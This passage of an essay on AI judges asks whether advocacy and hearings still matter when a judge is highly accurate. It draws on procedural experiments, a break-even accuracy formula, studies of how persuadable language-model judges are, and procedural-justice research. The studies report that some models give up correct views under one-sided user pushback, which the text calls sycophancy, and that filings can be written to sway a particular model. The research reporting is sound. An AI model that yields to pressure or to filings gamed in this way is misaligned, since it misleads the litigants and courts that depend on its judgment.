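The students had no personal knowledge of the fight, though. They learned everything from a stock of facts that anyone could buy, so the experiment can measure effort and selective reporting but not what happens when a party witnessed the events.

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) came closer to that situation. In each dispute, one party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and had information that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the evidence while a referee stayed passive. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the whole inquiry and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the outcome.

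The inquisitorial referee uncovered more hidden facts and decided more accurately when Mr. Wrong's secret was completely private, but the adversarial procedure did better on both counts when his opponent, "Mr. Right", had a clue about the secret. A plausible explanation is that the clue told Mr. Right what to ask about, and the adversarial procedure let him ask.

These experiments also produced evidence against Shin. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at cases where the decisive facts never came out, which is where Shin's arbitrator should gain by placing the burden of proof well. In those cases the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. Adversarial referees tended to divide the money equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model would suggest. Shin may still be right about what an ideal judge could infer from silence, and an AI judge might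 infer it, but the people in these experiments did not seem to.

### An AI judge that investigates

The AI system in the kitchen case decides from whatever file it receives, but a court could build one that gathers evidence itself. It could message both parties, ask who was in the house that day, request the contractor's invoices for cable, look up whether he applied for an electrical permit, and then ask each side follow-up questions. If this inquiry found the missing fact as often as the hearing did, accuracy in the opening example would rise to the same 98.0%, and the parties would not need to argue.

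An AI inquirer is a serious alternative, with advantages over both lawyers and human investigators. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost. But they think inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because under adversarial procedure each side's wealth limits how much it can investigate. A contractor with a lawyer may gather far more evidence than a homeowner without one. An AI inquirer could search equally hard for both, and if its work is nearly free, the adversarial system's cost advantage may also disappear.

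#### Facts that only a party knows

If a fact helps the person who knows it, the AI system can often get it without an opponent, just by asking. The question "Was anyone else present?" would be enough to bring the brother into the case. A system that takes the time to ask in plain language may do better than a rushed hearing at which the homeowner forgets to mention him.

But the homeowner may not know that a fact matters, and the system may have no information that it exists. Suppose she kept the old wiring because the contractor had told her it was safe. She may never mention this unless she can tell the story in her own words, and a form with ten fixed questions would probably miss it. The inquiry has to let her raise facts that nobody thought to ask about.

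A well-informed judge can also make people less willing to contribute evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing evidence is burdensome, better outside information can leave a decision-maker worse off. People who disagree each tend to expect new information to bring the other closer to their own view. If the homeowner believes she is right, she will expect the AI system's investigation to confirm it, and may not spend a day tracking down a witness. If enough people reason this way, the system could lose more evidence than it finds. The same paper shows that adding parties can do similar harm, so the result doesn't favor adversarial process in particular. When hiding evidence is burdensome instead, better outside information can encourage people to reveal more. A court could therefore limit the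 problem by making evidence easy to disclose and hard to hide.

#### Facts that a party wants to hide

An active judge looks strong here. Block and colleagues found that inquisitorial referees did better when only one party knew the hidden fact. An AI system that could order the contractor to hand over his log would not depend on his goodwill. It could also compare his answers with the invoices line by line and keep asking about anything that didn't fit.

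Cross-examination is less clearly useful than lawyers tend to assume. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, a party may hold one piece of evidence that suggests an answer and another that settles the matter, and can show the first while hiding the second. The opponent then asks questions designed to suggest that something is missing, and an honest witness sometimes fails this test.

Fluet and Lanzi find that, for a given body of evidence, cross-examination alone replaces some errors in favour of the witness's side with errors in favour of the questioner's side, without reducing errors overall. Both sides also gather less evidence, because it is less likely to win them the case. Letting the witness's own lawyer ask further questions corrects some of the false impressions left by cross-examination and makes errors less frequent, though both sides still gather less evidence. Questions from the court can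 replace those from the witness's lawyer.

This suggests that a neutral questioner, such as an AI inquirer, can do at least part of the lawyers' job. But a party can still be partisan when the inquiry is neutral. When Lind and colleagues paired a partisan student with a neutral one, balanced evidence reached the judge as 60–40 in favour of the partisan's client. The record may tilt in the same way if the contractor hires an advocate to feed documents to the AI system while the homeowner relies on the system to find her documents.

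#### Evidence that is fake

Milgrom and Roberts, like Dewatripont and Tirole in the basic version of their model, assume that nobody forges evidence, though real parties can. In Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, each party can misrepresent the evidence in its own favour, but at a cost. The parties never both testify. One testifies when the evidence strongly favours its side, and neither testifies when the evidence is close to what the judge expected.

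Evidence that can be forged is still useful if lying is harder or riskier than telling the truth. Sanchirico builds a theory of evidence on this difference in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*. A contractor with a signed order can produce it at once, while one without must go to the trouble and risk of faking it. Sanchirico even argues that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice for a legal system. The danger for an AI inquirer is that software could make a fake text message as easy and safe to produce as a real one, in which case the judge could no longer learn anything from it.

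The system can check a doubtful message against the phone company's records. If those records are gone, the best remaining check may be to ask the homeowner, who knows whether she sent it. She can answer quickly, and may find the real conversation on her own phone, but only if somebody shows her the message. An inquiry that questioned each side separately and never showed them each other's evidence would lose this check.

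#### Questions that nobody asked

Investigators have trouble noticing their own omissions. An AI system might form a theory of the case after four questions, become confident, and stop, as Lind and colleagues' neutral students seem to have done. If it never asks whether the contractor replaced the wiring because he had damaged it himself, its transcript will still look complete. If every court uses the same system, it may omit the same question in thousands of cases.

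A second AI system could review the transcript for gaps and would probably catch many of them. It could flag that nobody had asked about damage in general, but it would have no record of the loud bang the homeowner heard from the kitchen on the Tuesday afternoon. Like Mr. Right with his clue, she doesn't have the proof but knows where to look for it, and she loses $3,000 if nobody does.

She can use this knowledge without questioning the contractor herself. Fluet and Lanzi mention a proposal for hearings about sexual assault on American college campuses, under which the accused student would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones. An AI judge could do the same for both sides and, with less pressure on its time than a human examiner, could ask nearly all of the questions. It would have to explain why it refused any question, since otherwise the omission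 might go unnoticed again.

An active AI judge could therefore do most of what lawyers do to build a record, including searching for documents, asking follow-up questions and comparing accounts. The parties would still have to tell it what they know, see and answer the evidence against them, and point out what it has failed to ask, but none of this requires legal argument. So for fact-finding, the second premise of the redundancy argument could be true of advocates, but it would still be false of the parties.

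## Whether argument improves a judgment when the facts are already in

Suppose the AI inquiry has collected the account of the homeowner's brother and the contractor's log, and both sides agree that nothing is missing. The record shows that the homeowner wrote "OK, that works" an hour after the contractor quoted a price for the rewiring, and the judge is inclined to treat her message as an order. The homeowner then points out that the contractor had sent another message in between, asking to deliver the tiles on Thursday, and that she was replying to that one. Her argument tells the judge how to read messages that were already in the file, and it adds no new evidence.

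A judge that is right nearly every time would probably have noticed the tiles without her help. The contractor will argue too, and if he argues well, he may talk the judge out of a correct reading. So hearing argument improves accuracy only if it corrects more decisions than it makes wrong.

Legal systems differ on who should gather evidence, but they tend to let the parties argue over it. The law professor Damaska explains in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* that even in the inquisitorial courts of continental Europe, each side gives a one-sided assessment after all the evidence has been presented, and the defence speaks last.

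### The tendency to judge too soon

In 1958, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall defended advocacy for a reason that applies even when it uncovers no new evidence. Writing for a joint conference on lawyers' professional responsibility, they argued that it counters the human tendency to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". A judge who has seen many homeowners refuse to pay for work they ordered may think, after a few pages, that this case is another one. Details that fit the pattern then stand out, and a message about tiles seems irrelevant. Opposing advocates are supposed to keep the question open until the judge has heard both sides. Markus similarly argues in *A Theory of Trial Advocacy* that when an inquisitorial tribunal comes to prefer one answer early, it starts to select and interpret evidence as an advocate would.

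Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested the idea in 1972, using a case about a tavern fight much like the one in Lind and colleagues' later experiment. According to Damaska, college students heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that the defendant had acted in lawful self-defence and 25 suggesting that he had not. The experimenters had led half the students to expect that he was guilty. In the adversarial version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each announced the 25 statements for their side. In the other version, one person announced all 50, sorted into the same two groups.

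Students with no prior expectation decided about the same way whether they heard one speaker or two. Those who expected guilt convicted significantly more often when they heard only one. The difference was largest partway through, when the students listening to a single speaker had heard only the statements that suggested guilt.

Damaska objects that the students' task was more like hearing closing arguments than hearing evidence, because they took the statements as true and only had to draw a conclusion. This makes the experiment a poor guide to how trials establish facts, but a better one to what happens when the facts are fixed.

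His other objections are more damaging. The experiment had no independent standard for the right verdict, so the students who followed their expectation may have been correct. The evidence was also perfectly balanced, which allowed their expectation to tip the decision. If 40 statements had pointed one way and 10 the other, a second speaker might have made no difference.

Oddly, the second speaker also helped without adding any new points. Perhaps seeing someone at a table marked "defense" reminded the students that there was another side. Students who began with an open mind did not seem to need that reminder, and a language model may not either. Fuller and Randall's argument therefore applies to an AI judge mainly if it starts a case with expectations. Some do, such as the sentencing models that tended to treat rural defendants more harshly.

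### When argument does more harm than good

In *Herring v. New York* (1975), a judge trying an attempted robbery case without a jury refused to hear closing arguments after the evidence was finished, and convicted the defendant. The U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside. It accepted that many closing arguments do not change a judge's mind, but reasoned that some will "correct a premature misjudgment", and that a judge has no certain way to tell in advance which ones will.

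The defence had conflicting testimony to argue about. The victim testified that he was with a police officer when they found the defendant at about 6:45 p.m. The officer testified that the two of them had separated at about 6:30 and that he first saw the defendant an hour later. But Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, pointed out that the defence lawyer had already raised most of the weaknesses in the case when he asked for a dismissal. Rehnquist thought the refusal's practical effect on the verdict must have been "close to nothing".

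The majority worried that the judge's memory had faded over a weekend break in the trial, but that concern does not carry over to AI, because a model can reread the transcript. The point about not knowing in advance does carry over, since any judge who is sometimes wrong might be wrong this time. But the majority considered only the mistakes that argument corrects, and not the mistakes that a good argument for the wrong side can create.

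A simple rule takes both effects into account. Let *q* be the probability that the judge's view is right before argument, *c* the probability that argument corrects a wrong view, and *h* the probability that it spoils a right one. Argument then corrects (1 − *q*)*c* of all decisions and spoils *qh* of them:

gain in accuracy = (1 − *q*)*c* − *qh*

This is positive only when *q* is less than *c*/(*c* + *h*), which we can call the break-even accuracy.

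Suppose, using invented numbers, that argument corrects 30% of a judge's wrong decisions and spoils 5% of the right ones. Argument then raises accuracy only if the judge starts out right less than 85.7% of the time (0.30/0.35). For a judge who starts out right 70% of the time, argument corrects 9 decisions in every 100 and spoils 3.5, so accuracy rises by 5.5 percentage points. For a judge who starts out right 98% of the time, only 2 decisions in 100 are wrong. Argument corrects 0.6 of those on average and spoils 4.9 of the other 98, so accuracy falls by 4.3 points.

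If that is realistic, advocacy before a very accurate judge costs accuracy as well as money, and the redundancy argument is stronger than it first looked. But the result depends heavily on how easily argument spoils a right view. Keeping *c* at 30%:

| Right views spoiled (*h*) | Break-even accuracy | Change for a 70% judge | Change for a 98% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.7% | +5.5 points | −4.3 points |
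| 1% | 96.8% | +8.3 points | −0.4 points |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | +8.9 points | +0.5 points |

For the 98% judge to benefit, argument must be more than 49 times as likely to correct a wrong view as to overturn a right one. A judge that accurate is probably also good at recognising bad arguments, so argument may rarely overturn its right views. A judge who gave every argument exactly the weight it deserved would never lose accuracy on average by listening, since it could always disregard what it heard. But the 98% judge's few mistakes may be difficult ones that argument rarely corrects, so *c* could be small too.

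Both probabilities also vary from case to case. The imaginary court's system is right about 99.9% of its 9,000 easy claims and 81% of its 1,000 disputed ones. If *c* is 30% and *h* is 5%, argument would correct 57 of the disputed claims and spoil about 40, a small improvement. Among the easy claims, it would correct about 3 and spoil about 450. The figure of 450 is unrealistic, because nobody can win 5% of the time on behalf of a customer who never paid and has no defence. In easy cases, *h* must be close to zero, so argument mostly wastes time and does little harm, whereas in disputed cases it could do real good or real harm.

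The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which a criminal court would not. Damaska notes that reducing false convictions is a different aim from reducing total errors. Suppose a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the defence may argue whenever the judge is inclined to convict. With the original *c* and *h*, the break-even accuracy rises from 85.7% to 98.4%. Even if 98% of the judge's inclinations to convict were right, hearing the defence would be worthwhile.

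### How far advocates sway AI judges

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, measured how much an AI judge's decision depends on who argues each side. They took 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, and together they produced 1,200.

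The judges were 20 configurations of AI models, most of them the same model with more or less reasoning. In each trial, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates. Across some 24,000 trials, each advocate argued for either party at random, so a judge whose decisions did not depend on the advocates would let each of them win about half the time. Persuadability measures how far the results depart from that:

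persuadability = |wins by advocate A − wins by advocate B| / (2 × number of trials between them)

If one advocate wins 75% of the trials, the judge's persuadability for that pair is 0.25. If one wins every time, it is 0.5. For an overall score, Suttle and Lillis added the differences in wins for all six pairs of advocates and divided by twice the total number of trials.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Overall scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest (usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o), it won 63% to just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. DeepSeek's chat model was the most easily swayed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges, the strongest advocate beat the weakest 66% to 79% of the time.

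The lowest overall scores slightly overstate the effect. The formula counts a difference in either direction as persuasion, so with about 100 trials per pair, a judge deciding at random would still score around 0.04. But every judge's result was statistically significant, and chance can't explain an advocate winning 79% of the time.

These results show that two people with the same hard case could get different decisions because one had a better advocate. We can't use them to estimate *c* or *h*, because the cases have no agreed right answer. Suttle and Lillis chose hard cases on purpose and expect competent judges to decide easy ones the same way regardless of who argues.

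The order of the arguments also matters. Suttle and Lillis reran the contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in reverse order, and the decision changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of this is ordinary variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest figure, and without arguments it gave its usual answer about 92% of the time, so two identical runs could have differed almost as often. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to explain this way. With the larger reasoning budget, it gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments, but reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions. A court could at least detect this problem easily by running each case in both orders and treating a changed decision as a sign of doubt.

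### Why a judge may be hard to persuade

An excellent judge and a useless one could both have a persuadability of zero. If a judge works out the right answer and keeps to it whoever argues, each advocate will win half the time. The same will happen if the judge can't follow the arguments and picks a winner at random.

GPT-5-nano, a small model, seems to have been closer to the random judge at minimal reasoning. It had the lowest overall persuadability of the 20, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the order was reversed. It consistently favoured one party in only about half of cases, compared with more than four-fifths for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget.

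Suttle and Lillis separated the two explanations by presenting an argument from only one side. They first had each judge decide from the facts and the legal question alone, then presented the case again with an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. GPT-5-nano switched sides in 82% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in 7% to 11%, depending on its reasoning budget. Its predecessor had also been hard to persuade when both sides argued.

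A weak judge may find almost any competent argument convincing. Two opposing arguments then cancel out and the judge appears firm, but a single argument sways it. The larger commercial models mostly kept to their own view in both situations, which is consistent with their having formed one. But a judge can be confidently wrong and hard to move, in which case *c* is low and argument has little chance to help.

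### Hearing one side or both

In a second version of the one-sided test, Suttle and Lillis included the judge's own earlier decision and presented the opposing argument as a reply from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less firm in this version, switching sides in 55% to 66% of trials, compared with 11% to 18% when it saw the argument without its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 became slightly less likely to switch. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it.

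Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found the same weakness on questions that do have right answers. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, and used those on which two models disagreed. In one condition, a model answered, and a user then replied with the other model's answer. In another, the model saw both answers side by side and had to choose the more accurate one. The models accepted the opposing answer more often when it came as a user's reply.

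Kim and Khashabi recorded separately how often a model abandoned a right answer and how often it abandoned a wrong one, which are *h* and *c* for these questions. Models were more likely to give way when an objection included detailed reasoning, even if the conclusion was wrong. They also gave way more often to casual objections with little or no justification, such as a bare "The answer should be C", than to formal critiques. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better, but objections that persuade without giving reasons are likely to spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones.

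Showing a court's AI system both sides' arguments together, before it reaches a decision, should be safer than having it issue a provisional decision and inviting the losing party to respond. Hearing only from the loser might save time, since the winner has no reason to object, but it would recreate the kind of exchange in which models tend to give way too easily. Suttle and Lillis make the same point about sycophancy, noting that when two parties want opposite things, there is no single user for the model to please.

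So an opponent can be useful even to a judge who needs no help reading the file, because the opponent's argument protects a correct view from one-sided pressure. This is a reason to hear both sides if the court hears either, but the court could also hear neither.

### Better law or better writing

An advocate might win by raising a point the judge had overlooked, or by making the same points more attractively. Only the first gives the judge a reason to change its mind. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to tell the two apart.

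Half of the arguments came from advocates who had seen a summary of what the real lawyers argued. If the better advocates won by finding better points, these summaries should have helped the weaker ones catch up. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges when advocates had the summaries, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant. Suttle and Lillis then had a model argue against itself, with only one side given the summary. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates between 51% and 68%. Legal content therefore makes some difference, but usually not much.

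The results by country weakly support the same conclusion. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the quality of the advocate mattered more in the American cases than in the Irish ones. That would make sense if the judges were recognising good legal points, since models probably contain more information about American law than Irish law. But there were only five cases from each country, and the American ones may just have left more room for argument.

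Other results suggest that the AI judges responded to something besides legal quality. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so human opinion is an unreliable standard here. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest.

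The judge models also responded differently to the number of arguments. The side with more separate arguments won 57% to 59% of the time when the judge was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but only 43% to 45% of the time when it was Gemini 3 Pro. There is no obvious legal reason for either pattern, and a party who knew which model would decide could adjust its filing accordingly. More generally, a court would have to guard against filings written to sway a model rather than inform it.

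### When one side has the better advocate

According to the redundancy argument, advocacy favours the party with the better advocate, and Suttle and Lillis's figures support this for hard cases. A contractor who has a payment dispute every month may subscribe to the best legal AI, while the homeowner writes her own reply or uses an older free model. That difference could decide a close case, whereas a judge who heard no argument would at least treat both parties alike.

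But AI could also narrow the gap between advocates. The weakest advocate in the experiment was the oldest of the four models, and a court could give both parties the strongest one at little cost. Legal aid budgets have never been able to give every homeowner as good a lawyer as the contractor's. The court could also set the same word limit for both sides, as Suttle and Lillis did. If the reason for abolishing argument is that advocates are unequal, courts could try to make them equal instead.

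Giving both sides the same tools would not guarantee an equal contest. The contractor could still pay someone to improve on what the court provides, and he has been through this kind of dispute before. A court could limit outside help by accepting only arguments written with its own system, but a party who distrusted that system would then have no other way to argue.

Equality also doesn't settle whether argument makes decisions more accurate. A better advocate for the homeowner makes the judge more likely to notice the message about the tiles if she is right, and to believe an ingenious excuse if she is wrong. Better advocates on both sides may raise *c* and *h* together. Argument improves accuracy only if the correct side is sufficiently easier to argue. Experiments on AI debate try to test whether it is.

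Another remedy is to make the judge responsible for correcting the imbalance. *Adversary System* compares this to modern governments stepping in when competitive markets fail. An AI judge could write the best argument it can find for each side and compare these with the parties' submissions before deciding. It might be fairer than human advocates. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) suggests that playing an adversarial role distorts how people interpret the evidence in their own case, so the contractor's lawyer may sincerely fail to see why the tiles matter.

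If the judge can argue both sides well, the parties' own arguments add much less once the facts are in. The remaining risk is that the judge's arguments will omit whatever the judge overlooked. A system that skipped the tiles when reading the file could skip them again when writing the homeowner's case. The homeowner is unlikely to overlook them, because she remembers what she was saying "OK" to.

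## Why being heard makes people accept a decision

Suppose the homeowner explains about the tiles and the AI judge finds for the contractor anyway. She owes the same $3,000 she would have owed if nobody had asked for her side. Yet people in her position usually think the procedure was fairer if they had a chance to speak, a finding psychologists call the voice effect.

If the voice effect makes losers more willing to pay, a court has a reason to hold hearings even when they never improve a decision. The redundancy argument's first premise, that advocacy exists to produce correct decisions, would then be incomplete. But people may want to be heard mainly because they can't tell how good the judge is. In that case, a judge known to be right nearly every time could stop holding hearings and lose little goodwill.

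### Speaking before and after the decision

Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book, *Procedural Justice: A Psychological Analysis*, reported some of the first experiments on how litigants feel about a procedure, apart from how they feel about winning. In one of them, students played rival companies in a business game, and a company accused of stealing its competitor's ideas was tried. In the adversarial version, each side had its own lawyer. In the inquisitorial version, a single lawyer who answered to the judge presented the case for both. The experimenters fixed the verdicts in advance so they could compare the two procedures separately for winners and losers. Both groups were more satisfied after the adversarial trial.

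This experiment can't show which part of the adversarial trial people liked, because they had a lawyer of their own, some control over the evidence, and a chance to tell their story all at once. Later researchers concentrated on the chance to speak.

In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether speaking matters when it can't change anything. They gave students a task and set a target for how much to complete. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some never. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. The students' sense of control over the target explained only part of the effect of speaking on their ratings.

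### Influence and standing

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) summarises the two usual explanations of the voice effect. On the instrumental account, people value speaking because it might get them a better result. On the relational account, they value it because an authority that listens acknowledges them as members of the community whose views count. The 1990 experiment suggests that both are partly right, since speaking in time to affect the decision was better than speaking too late, and speaking too late was better than silence.

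On the instrumental account, people want to influence a decision so that they can win, and an accurate judge helps only those who deserve to. A homeowner who is in the right, and trusts the judge to see it, has no need to influence the decision. But a contractor who knows he overcharged still wants influence, and an accurate judge gives him less of it.

On the relational account, accuracy seems irrelevant, because a system does not show the homeowner regard just by reading her messages correctly. It is doubtful that a machine can show regard at all, but the court may show it by choosing to ask her, just as a government office can insult someone with a letter that a computer printed.

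A hearing doesn't help people accept a decision if they think the hearing is a pretence. Chen and colleagues cite research in which speaking made a procedure seem *less* fair when people thought their words had little influence. That is hard to reconcile with the 1990 result, unless people value a chance to speak that is offered honestly but resent one that is falsely presented as influential.

An accurate judge makes this problem worse. In the earlier example, argument corrected only about 6 in 1,000 decisions by the 98% accurate judge. If a court published such a figure, many litigants might decide that the hearing was for show, even though the judge considered everything they said.

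The voice effect also supports giving people a chance to speak, but not a full adversarial process. The students in the 1990 experiment had no lawyer, no opponent and no control over anyone else's evidence. An AI inquirer that asked the homeowner for her account and let her tell it in her own way might give her most of what those students had.

### From fair treatment to obedience

In *Why People Obey the Law*, based on interviews with Chicago residents, the psychologist Tom Tyler gave an influential reason for courts to care how litigants feel. People who think an authority treats them fairly are more likely to see it as legitimate, and people who see it as legitimate are more likely to obey it, even when they expect no punishment. Legitimacy here means perceived legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to decide and should be obeyed, whether or not that belief is correct.

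If Tyler is right, a court that abolishes hearings to save money may spend some of the savings on enforcement. For example, if a hearing costs $40 and collecting from an unwilling loser costs $400, hearings pay for themselves when they persuade one loser in ten to pay voluntarily.

Researchers dispute whether fair treatment causes obedience. Much of the evidence comes from surveys, and people who already respect the courts may both describe them as fair and obey them. The political scientist James Gibson raised this problem in an exchange with Tyler about the U.S. Supreme Court. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied in 1991 that people's views of the Court's procedures do affect how they see its authority. In a 2017 review, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that research had still not established that fairer treatment makes people more law-abiding.

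The evidence is strongest for the first step, that being heard makes a procedure seem fairer. Experimenters have assigned people at random to speak or stay silent, and the speakers rated the procedure fairer, so prior respect for the authority can't explain the difference. The later steps are harder to test because researchers can't easily assign people at random to years of fair or unfair treatment by the courts. We can therefore be more confident that hearings make decisions seem fairer than that they make losing parties pay what they owe.

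### When people already know whether to trust the judge

Most people who receive an official decision can't tell whether it is a good one. *On the Role of Perceived Procedural Justice in Citizens' Reactions* (Van den Bos, van der Velden and Lind, 2014) explains that citizens rarely know how the authority dealt with similar cases or why it decided as it did. The homeowner knows her own dispute well but has never seen the court's other kitchen cases.

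Fairness heuristic theory holds that people deal with this by relying on what they can see. The homeowner can't inspect the judge's competence or motives, but she can notice whether the judge let her speak. She treats the hearing as a sign that the judge is trustworthy, so she accepts the decision more easily. In *Toward understanding why fairness matters*, Van den Bos and Miedema (2000) argue more broadly that people care more about fair treatment when they feel unsure about anything that matters to them.

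According to the theory, people use procedure as a substitute for information about the authority, so they should care less about procedure once they have that information. This prediction matters a great deal for accurate judges. *When do we need procedural fairness?* (Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind, 1998) reports two experiments that tested it. When people did not know whether an authority could be trusted, they reacted more positively to its decisions if it used a fair procedure. The procedure made less difference when they knew whether the authority could be trusted, even if they knew that it could not.

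The result for untrustworthy authorities helps to rule out the simpler explanation that people stop paying attention once they like the judge. The homeowner learns nothing useful from a polite hearing if she knows that the judge takes bribes. She also learns little from it if she knows that the judge is honest and nearly always right, because she already has better evidence.

Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind found that procedure had a weaker effect on people when they had information about whether they could trust the authority. This is the best psychological support for the redundancy argument. Hearings may be reassuring partly because courts have never been able to show litigants how often they are right, and a court that could show this might not need to reassure them in any other way. But the finding doesn't mean that procedure was unimportant to people who had that information, and later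 studies disagree about how trust changes its effect.

De Cremer and Tyler (2007), in *The effects of trust in authority and procedural fairness on cooperation*, found in two experiments and two field studies that fair procedures increased cooperation mainly when people trusted the authority. Van Dijke and Verboon (2010), in *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects*, found nearly the opposite for taxes. In an experiment and a field study, fair treatment by the tax office increased voluntary compliance mainly among citizens who had little trust in the authorities.

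| | What the study measured | When fair procedure mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind | Reactions to a decision | People had no information about trust |
| De Cremer and Tyler | Cooperation | Trust was high |
| Van Dijke and Verboon | Voluntary tax compliance | Trust was low |

The 1998 and 2010 results may be compatible. Many taxpayers who report low trust are probably unsure about the tax office rather than certain it is dishonest, so they still have a reason to watch how it behaves. The 2007 result is harder to reconcile with them. De Cremer and Tyler reasoned that fair procedures have less influence when people distrust the authority using them, perhaps because people see the procedures as a show. Cooperation may also require more than accepting a decision does. Someone who knows a judge is competent may accept losing but still need to feel respected before doing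 anything extra for the court.

If paying a judgment on time is like accepting a decision, the homeowner's trust in an accurate system could replace the hearing. If it is more like cooperating, a hearing would do more to encourage payment when the homeowner trusts the system.

### Why trust can make a missing hearing worse

Two sets of studies suggest another risk for trusted authorities. Brockner, Bianchi and Van den Bos report five studies of employees' trust in management. Employees with high trust reacted particularly badly to an unfavourable outcome combined with an unfair procedure, while those with low trust reacted especially well to a favourable outcome combined with a fair procedure. Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos found the same pattern in three further studies. To explain it, they propose that people react most strongly when their treatment differs from what they expected.

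On this evidence, the litigants most likely to be upset are those who trusted the court, lost, and never got to speak. A court's reputation for accuracy could create this disappointment by encouraging that trust. Winners would probably not mind going unheard, so a survey of all litigants might show high satisfaction even if a smaller group of losers were very angry.

Van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer (2010) argue in *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects* that unfair procedures reduce trust most when the authority has a lot of power over people. An AI court whose decisions nobody could avoid would have that kind of power.

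But these findings concern procedures that people see as unfair, and a decision without a hearing does not always seem unfair. Drivers, for example, don't expect a chance to explain themselves before a speed camera photographs them. Chen and colleagues note that losing the chance to speak is especially aggravating where people expect to have one. If automated decisions became normal for small claims, people might no longer expect a hearing, and its absence might bother them less.

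Trust also depends on more than accuracy. The homeowner may believe the system is right 99 times in 100 and still distrust the officials who bought it, or suspect they could change its settings next year. Neither a hearing nor a better accuracy score would settle those doubts.

### What a loser would have to believe

Accuracy can replace a hearing only if litigants know how accurate the judge is and believe it. Convincing the losers matters most, because winners rarely need persuading to accept a decision.

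The homeowner has evidence of her own. She remembers what she said in her kitchen. Suppose she is 95% sure that she never ordered the rewiring, and the court tells her that its system is right 99% of the time, no matter which side deserves to win. Bayes' rule gives the confidence she should have after losing, where *p* is her confidence beforehand and *a* is the system's accuracy:

probability that she was right = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

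The answer is about 16%. If she believes the accuracy figure, she should conclude that she probably misremembered. But the result changes a lot with her initial confidence and with the accuracy figure that applies to her case:

| Her confidence before the decision | After losing to a 99% judge | After losing to an 81% judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 48% |
| 95% | 16% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 99.6% |

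A homeowner who is almost certain about what she said can accept that the system is highly accurate and still reasonably think it got her case wrong. People this certain are probably common in court, because those with doubts have more reason to settle.

The 81% column shows the imaginary court's accuracy on disputed claims. A loser who knew that figure would have much less reason to defer to the court than one who knew only its 98% average accuracy. So a court that wants its accuracy to persuade losers has to publish that accuracy by type of case.

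The formula also assumes the system's mistakes are unrelated to the homeowner's reasons for being confident. If she is confident because her brother heard the conversation, and she knows the system had no information about him, she should give the decision less weight than the table shows. A hearing would remove that reason to discount the decision. Answering her point about the tiles might convince her more than raising the court's accuracy from 99% to 99.5%.

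### Two experiments on robot judges

Chen and colleagues tested how people react to AI judges by asking Americans to read short stories about a man called John Smith. In their first study, each of the 1,710 participants read one of three stories, all of which ended with John losing. In one, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera that he thought had a smudged lens. In another, he was seeking bail, and in the third, he had pleaded guilty to manslaughter and was waiting for his sentence.

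The stories varied in whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the decision was made. In the AI hearing, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second study repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

| Change in fairness rating | First study | Second study |
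|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision instead of opaque one | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People saw AI judges as less fair than human judges, which Chen and colleagues call the human-AI fairness gap. The size of the gap didn't vary significantly between the three stories. This is surprising, because one might expect people to mind an algorithm less when it examines a camera lens than when it chooses a prison sentence.

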